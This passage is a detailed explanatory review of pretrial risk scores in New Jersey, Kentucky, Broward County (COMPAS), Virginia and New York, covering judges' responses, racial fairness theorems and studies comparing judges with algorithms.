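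The best evidence that the PSA influenced anyone comes from police charging decisions. The share of indictable cases that police charged by warrant had fallen below the prediction, but it rose back toward the old level in the second half of 2017, after the attorney general lowered the police threshold in May. If the new threshold caused the rise, officers were paying attention to the score, but the change in policy, rather than the score itself, sent more people to jail. Isolating the score's effect requires comparing judges who see it with judges who do not, as in the randomized trials in Wisconsin and Utah. Kentucky offers a different test because it made scores mandatory before New Jersey did but kept money bail.

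### Are the forecasts out of date?

In *Danger Ahead* (2018), John Logan Koepke and David Robinson object that instruments like the PSA rely on outdated data. Researchers built them from the records of people released under the old system, often with no reminder of their court date and no help getting there. If a reform adds text messages, transport or treatment, more people will succeed on release. The old instrument will still label them high-risk, and judges will detain people who would now have come back. Koepke and Robinson call such outdated risk estimates "zombie predictions." The error is hard to discover because no one can observe whether a detained person would have returned to court, a problem known as selective labels.

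Because the PSA gives a score from 1 to 6 rather than a probability, its ranking could stay accurate as failure rates fell. But a framework that recommends detention at 6 depends on someone's belief about how often people with that score fail. If that rate falls and the threshold stays the same, the framework is outdated and the objection still holds.

In 2020 New Jersey's courts began letting people attend hearings by phone or video, and the appearance rate rose from about 90% to more than 97%, a sudden change of the kind Koepke and Robinson describe. Fewer hearings and other pandemic disruption may have contributed. Any failure-to-appear estimate based on earlier years would have been far too high.

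By contrast, more people picked up new charges as cases dragged on, so forecasts of new arrests from before the pandemic would have been too low. There was also little of the improved support that the objection depends on. The number of people on pretrial monitoring grew from 18,741 in 2018 to 45,794 in 2025, about 115 for each member of staff. The programme has no money for drug treatment, mental health care, housing or transport, and the extra $12.4 million that the courts have requested would go almost entirely to salaries.

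The New Jersey Judiciary checks the PSA each year by calculating scores for everyone charged, including people with a summons, and seeing what those on release did. These are the shares charged with a new offence, or with a new violent offence in the rows about the flag:

| PSA result | Arrested in 2021 | Arrested in 2022 | Arrested in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New criminal activity score of 1 | 11.6% | 13.0% | 10.9% |
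| New criminal activity score of 6 | 58.2% | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| Violence flag | 17.1% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| No violence flag | 8.5% | 8.5% | 7.7% |

The score still separates people well at the extremes, and nothing here suggests that a 6 exaggerates the chance of a new charge. The violence flag is weaker. It is associated with roughly double the rate of new violent charges, but about 80 to 84 of every 100 flagged people had none. In New Jersey, the flag combined with a current violent charge almost always produces a recommendation against release. When legislators asked for the PSA's "accuracy rate," the courts replied with figures like these and concluded that it works as designed. The figures show that the ranking holds up among released people, but not that the state has set its thresholds in the right place.

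The PSA has changed little. APPR still lists nine factors, and the points for failure to appear in the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) match those that Ben-Michael and colleagues printed five years later. Those researchers used Dane County cases to look for a better rule for the violence flag that they could be confident would do no worse than the existing one. They could improve the rule by flagging fewer people if they gave a new violent crime fairly little weight, but their method kept the existing rule if they gave it a lot. New data could therefore justify changing the points only after someone had decided how seriously to treat a violent crime compared with the harm of treating a harmless person as dangerous.

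## Kentucky's mandatory scores and how judges responded

Six years before New Jersey's reform, Kentucky tried a narrower one. In 2011 its legislature required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. It also made release without money the default for most defendants, but it kept money bail and let judges depart from the default.

### Deciding bail by telephone

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. Its first instrument was a six-question form from the Vera Institute of Justice. By 2011 the state used the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment (KPRA), which its pretrial agency had built from court records. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how the instrument worked.

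A pretrial officer interviewed the defendant after booking and called a judge within 24 hours. The officer gave the charges and the police account of the incident, and the judge decided in a few minutes. The defendant was not on the call, and no prosecutor had yet reviewed the charges. Kentucky bans commercial bondsmen, so a defendant who could not raise the full bail amount could not pay a bondsman a 10% fee to post it.

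The KPRA consisted of twelve yes-or-no questions:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Another case pending at the time of the new charge | 7 |
| Past conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| No verified local address for the past 12 months | 2 |
| Active warrant for a missed court date, or a past missed date | 2 |
| Past misdemeanor conviction | 2 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
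| Current charge is a class A, B or C felony | 1 |
| Missed court date on a criminal traffic charge | 1 |
| Past felony conviction | 1 |
| Past conviction for a violent crime | 1 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |
| Maximum | 24 |

The officer told the judge only whether the defendant's risk level was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). A man with a pending case, a misdemeanor conviction, a past missed court date and no verified address would have 13 points and be rated moderate. If the officer also could not verify that he had a job or someone supporting him, he would have 14 points and be rated high, and the judge would not know that he was one point above moderate.

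### What the 2011 law changed

House Bill 463 took effect on June 8, 2011, and left the KPRA's points and levels unchanged. Officers could previously leave the risk level out of the call, but now the judge had to consider it. The law said the court "shall" release low-risk defendants on recognizance or on an unsecured bond, which they owe only if they break the terms of release. A 2019 bill would have changed "shall" to "may." The 2011 law set the same default for moderate-risk defendants, but the judge also had to consider conditions such as supervision or drug testing. It set no default for high-risk defendants.

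A judge who wanted to override the default had to give a reason. Albright reports that in practice a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk," were enough.

About 90% of the cases in Albright's data were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without requiring money. To match what judges were already doing, the legislature would have had to set the cut-off at 4 points instead of 14. Lawmakers were therefore asking judges to become much more lenient.

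### A rise that faded

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), law professor Megan Stevenson used records of more than a million Kentucky criminal cases to compare bail decisions and outcomes before and after June 2011. She followed them for several years, so she could see whether an early change lasted.

The share of people released without having to post money rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, according to The Intercept (2020), but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the outlet. Kentucky had replaced the KPRA with the Public Safety Assessment in July 2013, so the decline continued under a second instrument. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2021) also reported that judges were ignoring the newer scores and still requiring money from low- and moderate-risk defendants.

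The increase in release orders without money bail was much larger than the increase in people released. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that full compliance with the law would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but it rose by 4. Many of the people who no longer had to pay would evidently have found the money anyway. Keeping their savings left them better off, but releasing them without payment did not reduce the jail population.

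Failures to appear and new crimes before trial also rose after the law. Some increase is likely whenever a state releases more people. Still, supporters had hoped that better forecasts would let judges release more people without such an increase, and that did not happen in Kentucky.

A before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of the score, because House Bill 463 made other changes too. The bill ran to about 150 pages, and one provision directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors. If the people who were easiest to release no longer reached the jail, those who did would have seemed harder to release on average, which could hide part of the law's effect.

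### How county differences widened the racial gap

After the law took effect, release without money rose more for white defendants than for Black defendants. Stevenson attributed the difference to judges in rural counties, who changed their practice more than judges elsewhere and had a larger share of white defendants. Once she accounted for these regional trends, she found no effect of risk assessment on racial disparities in detention.

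An invented example shows how this can happen. A rural county has 90 white and 10 Black defendants, and a city has 50 of each. Judges in both places start by releasing 30% of each group without money bail. After the law takes effect, the rural judges release 60% of each group and the city judges 40%. Across both places, the release rate rises to about 53% for white defendants and about 43% for Black defendants. The gap has grown from zero to almost 10 points even though each judge treats both groups alike.

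How often Kentucky judges released defendants without money bail varied widely by county. In 2018, they did so in 17% of cases in Boyd County and 65% in neighbouring Lawrence County, according to *Justice on a Budget*, an article in the *Kentucky Law Journal*. Both counties had the same statute and used the same risk assessment instrument. Statewide, nearly 60% of cases carried money bail, according to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice*.

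In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), the economist Alex Albright confirmed that judges in whiter counties responded more to the new default. She also found a racial disparity that geography did not explain, by comparing decisions made by the same judge in the same period. Judges overrode the default more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar moderate-risk white defendants, and so seem to have found a moderate score less reassuring when the defendant was Black.

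*Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, another *Kentucky Law Journal* article, draws on this research to suggest better training for judges and perhaps a complete overhaul of the algorithm. A new algorithm would not obviously help, because the difference Albright found arose after scoring, when judges decided whether to follow the default.

Albright's later work emphasizes differences between judges more. In a March 2024 draft, she reports that the recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores, and attributes this to some judges following the recommendations more than others. The 2025 version does not report racial results. The explanation based on differences between counties and judges therefore has firmer support than the claim that the same judge interpreted the same risk level differently depending on the defendant's race.

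### What happened at the cut-offs

In a 2025 study, Albright examined whether judges responded to the forecast or to the recommendation attached to it. Kentucky is an unusually good place to test this because the forecast existed before the recommendation did. She used about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, excluding offences for which police were to issue citations under the new law.

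She first compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which began to carry a recommendation in June 2011, with high-risk cases, which did not. Release without money rose by about 15 percentage points in the first group relative to the high-risk cases, from a starting rate of 31%. The first group made up about nine in ten cases, so this result is consistent with Stevenson's 13-point rise among all defendants. Even after the increase, judges were overriding the recommendation in roughly half the cases to which it applied.

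Albright then compared defendants with 13 points to those with 14. The two groups pose almost the same risk, but after June 2011 only those with 13 were recommended for release. The state's data recorded only risk levels, so she calculated each person's points from the underlying facts.

| | Extra release without money just below the high-risk line |
|---|---|
| Before the law | 6.5 percentage points |
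| After the law | 12.7 percentage points |
| Difference | 6.2 percentage points |

The gap before the law probably arose because judges were told that people just below the line were "moderate" rather than "high" risk, and because those people were less likely to have a past felony conviction. Both were still true after the law, so subtracting the earlier gap from the later one should leave the effect of the recommendation. Among people who scored 14, judges released only 16% without requiring money, so an increase of 6.2 percentage points is a relative increase of about 40%.

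Some judges may not have heard the risk level before the law made it compulsory, in which case part of the 6.2 points comes from learning the level. Albright estimated how often judges already used the levels by looking at the line between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. Crossing that line changed the release rate by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. The ratio suggests that judges already used the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% gives an estimate between 4.6 and 6.2 points.

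She also looked at people charged with a misdemeanor who had no risk points. Judges hardly need an instrument to see that these people are low risk, but their rate of release without money also rose, by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

These results are good evidence that a recommendation can change judges' decisions even when it gives them no new information. The estimate at the cut-off is less precise than it looks, because the data cover fewer than three months before the law. The study also ends in 2013, so it captures the strong early response but not its later decline.

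Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that the legislature advised the release. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* offers some support for this from recommendations to detain. Judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow these recommendations for high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards, with little change in pretrial misconduct.

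But Kentucky's recommendation was also a legal default, and the statute used the word "shall." Judges may have released more people because they thought the law required it. Albright's data cannot show whether judges felt protected by the recommendation or obliged to follow it.

### Why judges depart from scores

In a national survey of judges by Matthew DeMichele and colleagues, 63% said they always or often agreed with risk scores, and 79% said their decisions always or often matched the recommendations. Esthappan (2024) cites those figures in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* and examines how judges decide when to agree with the scores. The study draws on interviews with 27 judges in four unnamed large urban courts and 50 hours of observation in one of them.

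Many of the judges doubted that scores measured the right things. Some thought points for unemployment or an unfinished education would count against poor defendants without showing that they were dangerous. One judge described a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack. His long record gave him a high score, and pretrial staff recommended the strictest conditions or electronic monitoring, but she refused. Esthappan later watched the same judge detain a man with a low score because his gun had an extended magazine, which the instrument did not count.

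Others used the score when it was convenient. One judge liked to examine what was behind a high score and decide whether he agreed with it, but he also said that scores helped most when he had rushed into court without reading the file. Another found them useful only at the extremes, because she learned little from a middling score that she would not have assumed. Several worried about news coverage if someone they released then hurt another person. One judge, watching stories about such releases, thought "that could have been any of us." Judges may face a public outcry over such a release, but they almost never hear about it when they jail someone harmless.

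Esthappan argues that judges invoke scores selectively to make punitive decisions look legitimate. The interviews support the claim that judges use scores selectively better than the claim that they do so to be punitive. One judge cited low scores to justify releasing defendants whom victims wanted locked up, and the judge in the crack case ignored a high score in order to be lenient. The interviews record only what judges say about their decisions, and Esthappan did not measure whether scores changed who went to jail.

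Some Kentucky judges gave a different reason for wanting discretion. *Judges*, an Advocate-Messenger article about a later bail bill, reports that Circuit Judge Jean Chenault Logue told lawmakers that releasing people with drug problems from jail could create more problems than it solved. A more accurate score would not settle such a disagreement, because a judge who sees jail as a way to keep someone off drugs is considering more than whether that person will return to court or commit a crime.

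### Experiments with lay participants

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested whether a score could change how much a person cares about risk, as well as how much risk the person sees. For example, two people could both think that a defendant has a 30% chance of failing, but only the one who had been shown a score might think that 30% was too high.

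Green and Chen recruited 2,140 lay participants, who considered either defendants awaiting trial or applicants for government loans. In the pretrial setting, seeing a score made participants' decisions more sensitive to increases in perceived risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan setting, participants became more risk-averse and gave out 8.3% less aid. These changes offset the benefit of more accurate predictions. In an earlier experiment, *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen had found that access to a score led lay participants to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white ones.

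None of the participants in these experiments was a judge deciding a real case. They had no caseload, no experience with defendants and no election to worry about. The experiments show that a score can change people's priorities, which a test of the score's accuracy would not detect, but they cannot show that this happened in Kentucky. Judges there received the score with advice to release, and at first they became more lenient.

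### Weak implementation or a weak forecast

Defenders of risk assessment can reply that Kentucky never really tried it. Advocates quoted by Esthappan expect scores to reduce bail and detention if judges get enough training and resources to follow them. The best evidence for their view is the difference between the 37 points that full compliance would have produced and the 4 that Kentucky got. Because judges overrode the scores so often, the small effect is weak evidence of whether the KPRA ranked people correctly.

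Kentucky's rules made the scores easy to disregard. A two-word reason was enough for an override, and The Intercept notes that judges faced no penalty for ignoring the scores. The problem extends to sentencing in Virginia, where *Judging Risk* found that judges varied widely in how they used a well-regarded instrument. The paper also notes that criminal justice lacks the detailed rules on risk assessment that other areas of law have.

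Full compliance, though, would mean that judges never departed from the default, even when they knew something important that the twelve questions missed. The law allowed overrides for that reason. Kentucky's release figures don't show whether judges' overrides are more accurate than the forecast. Judges also gradually returned to their earlier practices over several years, even though the state had long experience of scoring and a single pretrial agency for all 120 counties. Places with less experience or a more divided pretrial system could well do worse.

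Kentucky later tried a programme that did not depend on judges' cooperation and automatically released, without requiring bail, people arrested on low-level charges. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, estimates that it cut total hours in detention by 43%. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests by 0.7 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. These were the easiest people to release, so the result may not carry over to the moderate-risk felony defendants whom judges were most reluctant to free.

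## COMPAS in Broward County and the dispute over racial fairness

The best-known dispute over race and risk scores concerns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial product of Northpointe, a company now named Equivant. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, COMPAS scores come from 137 questions that are either answered by the defendant or filled in from criminal records. Northpointe told the reporters that education and employment factor into the scores, but would not disclose the calculation. The points behind the scores in Kentucky and New Jersey, by contrast, are public.

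Broward County, Florida, gave most people a COMPAS questionnaire when they entered the jail and used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) found that the scores also informed bail amounts in Fort Lauderdale. Each defendant received at least three scores, for the risk of new crime, violent crime and failure to appear. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the developer of COMPAS labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

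The article opened with two petty thefts. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a juvenile record of misdemeanors, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, and COMPAS gave her a risk score of 8. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted tools and got a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse. One pair of cases can't establish racial bias, and age could explain much of the gap between their scores, since the reporters found that youth raised scores more than any other factor they tested.

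### Matching scores to arrests

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the larger test. The reporters obtained scores for 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. They kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to county criminal records up to April 2016. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. The reporters counted a new offence that led to a jail booking within two years as a rearrest, but excluded traffic tickets and arrests for missing court.

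Northpointe's own guide gives two years as the period for the score, but that is not the pretrial period. A judge deciding on release needs to know what a defendant will do while the case is pending, and many of the arrests in the data probably came after the first case had ended. The reporters did not analyse the failure-to-appear score.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, object that Northpointe developed its recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. This is a fair warning about what the results mean, but it is also a criticism of Broward County, which was already giving judges those scores.

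For its main comparison, ProPublica used two years of records on 7,214 people and combined the medium and high labels into one "higher risk" group.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
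| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |

The false positive rate, the share of people with no new arrest who had a higher-risk label, was nearly twice as high for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) as for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest who had a low-risk label, was much higher for white defendants.

But the same 805 people are 37% of the 2,174 Black defendants with a higher-risk label, and the equivalent share for white defendants is slightly higher, at 41%. The 45% and 37% figures are easy to confuse, and ProPublica itself did so in its answer to Northpointe, where it described the 45% as a share of higher-risk defendants.

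### The defence of the score

Northpointe preferred to measure fairness by the share of defendants with a given label who were arrested again. That share was about 60% for both Black and white defendants labeled higher-risk, so a judge could draw the same conclusion from the label for either race. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* still maintains that the scales are equally accurate for Black and white people.

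Flores and colleagues reached a similar conclusion independently, using 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data. These are the shares with a new arrest within two years:

| COMPAS label | Any arrest: Black | Any arrest: white | Violent offence: Black | Violent offence: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% | 13% | 9% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% | 27% | 22% |
| High | 75% | 73% | 47% | 38% |

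The AUC was also nearly equal, at 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants. Once the researchers took the 10-point score into account, race added no statistically significant information about who would be arrested again.

The general score was therefore roughly calibrated by race, though less closely than its defenders suggest. Throughout the table, Black defendants had more new arrests than white defendants with the same label, especially for violence. If the score misjudged anyone relative to the arrest data, it was too lenient toward Black defendants. The score was clearly miscalibrated by sex. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of high-risk men but 47.5% of high-risk women had a new arrest within two years. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use.

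ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, even after it accounted for age, sex, earlier crimes, the seriousness of the charge and later arrests. This gap is hard to interpret because COMPAS also uses facts that ProPublica's model left out, such as education. If those facts help predict arrest and differ by race, a calibrated score would produce such a gap.

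### Why the error rates must differ

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 defendants receive scores that are either low or high. In both groups, 20% of people with a low score and 60% of people with a high score are arrested again, so the score is perfectly calibrated. Group A has more people with high scores than group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low score | 500 | 750 |
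| Low score, new arrest | 100 | 150 |
| High score | 500 | 250 |
| High score, new arrest | 300 | 150 |
| Overall arrest rate | 40% | 30% |
| High score, no new arrest | 200 | 100 |
| Everyone with no new arrest | 600 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 14% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 50% |

With this score, any group with a higher arrest rate will also have a higher false positive rate. A group's arrest rate can rise only if more of its members have high scores. Each additional high scorer adds 0.4 expected false alarms and lowers the expected number of people with no new arrest by 0.4. The false positive rate is false alarms divided by people with no new arrest, so it must rise.

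Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relationship for any high-risk label:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and p is the group's overall arrest rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of high-risk people who have a new arrest. For group A the formula gives 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.75, or 33%. If two groups have the same PPV but different arrest rates, they cannot also have both the same FPR and the same FNR. An instrument could equalise one of the two, but often only by greatly increasing the other. To bring the false positive rate for Black defendants in Broward County down to the white rate while keeping PPV equal, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to have a new arrest, instead of 28%.

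A related theorem covers scores with any number of values. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People with no new arrest have the same average score in both groups.
- People with a new arrest have the same average score in both groups.

They prove that all three can hold only if the groups have equal arrest rates or the score predicts perfectly. To see why, let p be a group's arrest rate, x the average score of its members with no new arrest, and y the average score of those with one. Calibration makes the group's average score equal its arrest rate, so p = py + (1 − p)x, which rearranges to x = p(1 − y + x). If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both only when x is 0 and y is 1, which means the score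 predicts perfectly.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions cannot all hold, even approximately, unless the groups' arrest rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result applies to any method of forecasting, including a judge's estimate of risk.

### Which measure a court should care about

The theorems don't determine which kind of equality a court should give up. In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) points out that calling this a trade-off assumes both measures capture something important. Long argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

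Mayson explains in *Bias In, Bias Out* what such equality would require. To lower group A's false positive rate to 14%, a county would have to give low labels to about 286 of the 500 people in group A whose risk is 60%, while everyone in group B with the same risk would keep the high label. People with the same risk would then be treated differently because of their group, and the county would give low labels to 68% of the people in group A who were later arrested. Mayson adds that nobody at a bail hearing knows who will have a new arrest, so a judge cannot treat people alike on that basis.

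She also cites Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who estimated from the Broward data that if the county equalised false positive rates without detaining more people, violent crime would rise by 7% and 17% of those detained would be low-risk.

These are good reasons not to alter the score, but the unequal burden remains. Chouldechova shows that when a high-risk label brings harsher treatment, people with no later arrest fare worse on average in the group with the higher false positive rate. In Broward County, differences in record did not fully explain the gap in false positive rates. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a medium or high score were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants after she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge.

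The harm from a false positive depends on how the county uses the label. It is small if the county sends high-risk defendants extra reminders, and large if it jails them. Error rates are therefore a better guide than calibration to the harm a policy does, though calibration is the better test of the score.

### Arrests as a measure of crime

Both sides in 2016 judged COMPAS by whether police later arrested the defendant. Suppose two men each have a 40% chance of committing a theft, but police make an arrest for half the thefts in one man's neighbourhood and a quarter of those in the other's. The men's chances of a new arrest are then 20% and 10%. An instrument calibrated to arrests will rate the man from the heavily policed neighbourhood as twice as risky, and later arrests will confirm the rating.

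Police have a lot of room to create such differences. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, they cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Mayson's clearest example of unequal enforcement is marijuana. Black and white Americans use it at about the same rate, but police have arrested Black people for it far more often. Federal investigators also found racial disparities in arrests in New Orleans, Ferguson and Baltimore that crime rates alone could not explain.

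Flores and colleagues wrote that the higher arrest rate among Black defendants, 52% against 39%, describes "the behavior of defendants and the criminal justice system", not a bias in the instrument. That is correct as far as it goes, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from defendants' behaviour. If much of it comes from policing, a score can pass every test in their article and still overstate the danger that Black defendants pose.

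Mayson also considers the possibility that some gaps in arrests reflect real differences between groups in the rates of some crimes, rather than policing, because segregation and poverty produce more crime in some places. Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp, who studied a federal instrument, regard arrests for violence as largely free of enforcement bias. Mayson takes no position on that. She argues that if arrests misrepresent crime, courts should find a better outcome to predict or stop predicting, but if crime rates differ, changing the instrument will not remove the difference.

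### Prediction as a mirror

Mayson mainly argues that the problem lies in prediction itself. Every forecast assumes that the future will resemble the past, so a racially unequal past produces racially unequal forecasts. She compares prediction to a mirror and criticises three popular remedies for the inequality it reflects.

One proposal is to remove race, and facts that correlate with it, from the instrument. Mayson warns that this could hurt Black defendants. For instance, if police in a city arrest Black residents on weaker grounds, a past arrest is weaker evidence of future crime for a Black defendant than for a white one, and an instrument that ignores race cannot correct for the difference.

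Another approach is to force equal results. Mayson cites a study of juvenile cases in which Richard Berk adjusted the data so that an algorithm would predict violence equally often for Black and white youths. The adjusted algorithm missed 92% of the later arrests for violence among white youths and 98% among Black youths. Since most violent crime occurs between people of the same race, she argues, Black victims would have suffered much of the harm.

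The last option is to abandon instruments and leave the forecast to judges, as more than a hundred civil rights organisations urged in 2018. But judges also look at criminal records and usually try to predict the same things. Mayson argues that their forecasts would therefore reflect the same racial disparities, only less clearly.

It is hard to dispute that judges rely on much of the same unequal evidence as risk assessment instruments. Data would be needed to show whether judges' forecasts are as unequal as an instrument's, or more so. A judge may discount a charge knowing that officers on a certain corner arrest everyone in sight, or may add a personal prejudice. An instrument does neither, and its scores leave a record that outsiders can test. ProPublica could test COMPAS despite its secret formula because Florida's public records law gave reporters access to the scores.

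Mayson also criticizes the existing instruments. She thinks it unacceptable to predict "any arrest" just because arrests are easy to measure, when the real concern is serious crime. If no data fairly represent serious crime, she argues, neither an instrument's forecast nor a judge's can justify coercion. When a forecast is sound, she wants courts to respond to high risk with support where possible, which would also make false positives less harmful.

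### Do instruments widen or narrow the gap?

In a 2018 survey, over 80% of public defenders believed that the instruments made racial disparities worse, according to the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's article *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness*. The survey measured opinion, so it cannot show whether they are right.

*An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells, 2023) directly compares a risk assessment instrument with judges in Prince William County, Virginia. It examines 1,990 cases from 2016 to 2019, almost evenly divided between Black and white defendants. The county used the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI), which considers the charge, criminal history, employment and drug use.

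| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| VPRAI recommended detention | 19.1% | 7.0% |
| Judge detained | 59.5% | 45.0% |

Whether the instrument was fairer than the judges depends on how one measures the racial gap. It recommended detention for Black defendants 2.7 times as often as for white defendants, while judges detained them 1.3 times as often. In percentage points, the judges' gap was slightly larger, at 14.5 points against the instrument's 12.1. The ratios also don't show that the share of Black defendants in detention would have fallen by two-thirds if judges had followed every recommendation.

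To measure how often the VPRAI and the judges were wrong, the researchers needed to know which defendants would have missed court or committed a new offence. The county's data contained neither outcome, so they inferred failure, meaning either one, with a statistical model. The model treats failure as a hidden variable linked to four facts: earlier missed court dates, unemployment, a history of drug abuse and earlier violent arrests. It also treats the VPRAI's recommendation and the judge's decision as imperfect guesses at whether a defendant would fail, and estimates how often each is wrong for each race.

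By these estimates, judges detained 51.4% of the Black defendants and 39.7% of the white defendants who would have succeeded on release. The VPRAI recommended detention for 86.0% of the Black defendants and 49.3% of the white defendants who would have failed. The researchers conclude that both the instrument and the judges treated Black defendants more harshly, and that the judges made more of these errors.

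The method avoids the selective labels problem because it does not need data on what released people did, but it relies heavily on the model. In the model, race can affect the two guesses but has no separate link to true failure, so any relevant difference between Black and white defendants that the four facts miss will look like bias. One of those facts is a count of arrests, so unequal policing still affects the results. The results also imply that about 97 of 100 people whom the VPRAI recommended detaining would have failed. Even among New Yorkers with the lowest release scores, only about 70 in 100 miss a court date. The model's "true failure" may therefore be closer to what the VPRAI measures than to what defendants would have done.

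The raw detention rates are firmer evidence than the estimated errors, and they fit a pattern found elsewhere. Hochstedler Webb and colleagues cite studies in which judges' overrides more often favoured white defendants and went against Black and Latino ones. Much of the racial gap in Kentucky and New York City also arose after scoring.

Still, good results for one instrument or group do not carry over to others. Mayson reports that Melissa Hamilton reanalysed the Broward data and found COMPAS significantly less accurate for Hispanic defendants than for white ones by several measures. This difference had not come up in the 2016 dispute, which was only about Black and white defendants.

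### Predicting only failure to appear

One way to rely less on arrests is to predict only whether a defendant will come to court, as New York does. Courts record missed hearings no matter where the defendant lives or how many officers patrol there, so a missed hearing is a much better measure of the defendant's behaviour than an arrest.

Predicting court attendance does not remove policing from the forecast. Police decide who becomes a defendant, and a person they arrest repeatedly has more court dates to miss. Instruments that predict attendance also use convictions and pending cases, which begin with arrests. Past attendance differs by race too. In Prince William County, Black defendants had missed an average of 0.16 earlier court dates and white defendants 0.07. If future attendance also differs, a calibrated score will again produce unequal error rates, because the arithmetic is the same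 whatever the instrument predicts.

A defendant may also miss a court date more because of poverty than to escape trial. HRDAG quotes a public defender who says of the instruments, "They don't ask why someone might miss court". A court can address many of those reasons with a reminder or bus fare, so it can more easily respond with help when an instrument wrongly predicts a missed date than when it wrongly predicts violence.

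Narrowing the forecast also would not stop judges from assessing danger without a score where they are allowed to consider it. The instrument would no longer reproduce the inequalities in arrest data, but judges still could when they read the same criminal records.

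## Comparing judges with machine predictions in New York and another large city

When judges in New York and Kentucky departed from the recommendation attached to a risk score, the release figures could not show whether the judge or the score was right. To find out, researchers have to compare the people a judge released with those a formula would have released. The selective labels problem makes this difficult, because some of the people the formula would have released were in jail, so researchers can't observe what they would have done if released.

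*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) uses New York City arrests to make the best-known comparison of judges with machine predictions. Two of the researchers, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, also worked on the theorem about calibration and error rates that bears on the COMPAS dispute.

### A model built from New York arrests

The data cover arrests from November 2008 to November 2013. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) later used the same records in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* and counted 1,460,462 cases, of which 758,027 required a judge to decide on release. Most of the others ended at arraignment, were heading for dismissal, or began with a ticket to appear in court. The records show the charge, the criminal record, any past missed hearings, the judge and the decision. For people who were released,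 they also show whether the person missed court.

Kleinberg and colleagues trained a gradient-boosted tree model on these records. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that sorts people into groups and gives each group an estimated risk. Boosting builds many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. For example, a first tree might give everyone who has missed a hearing a 30% risk. If people over 40 in that group miss court less often, a later tree lowers the estimate for them. A point scale usually adds the same number of points for a missed hearing at any age, so it would not capture this pattern.

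The judges in the data were already receiving recommendations from the New York City Criminal Justice Agency's older instrument.

### Ten defendants and two judges

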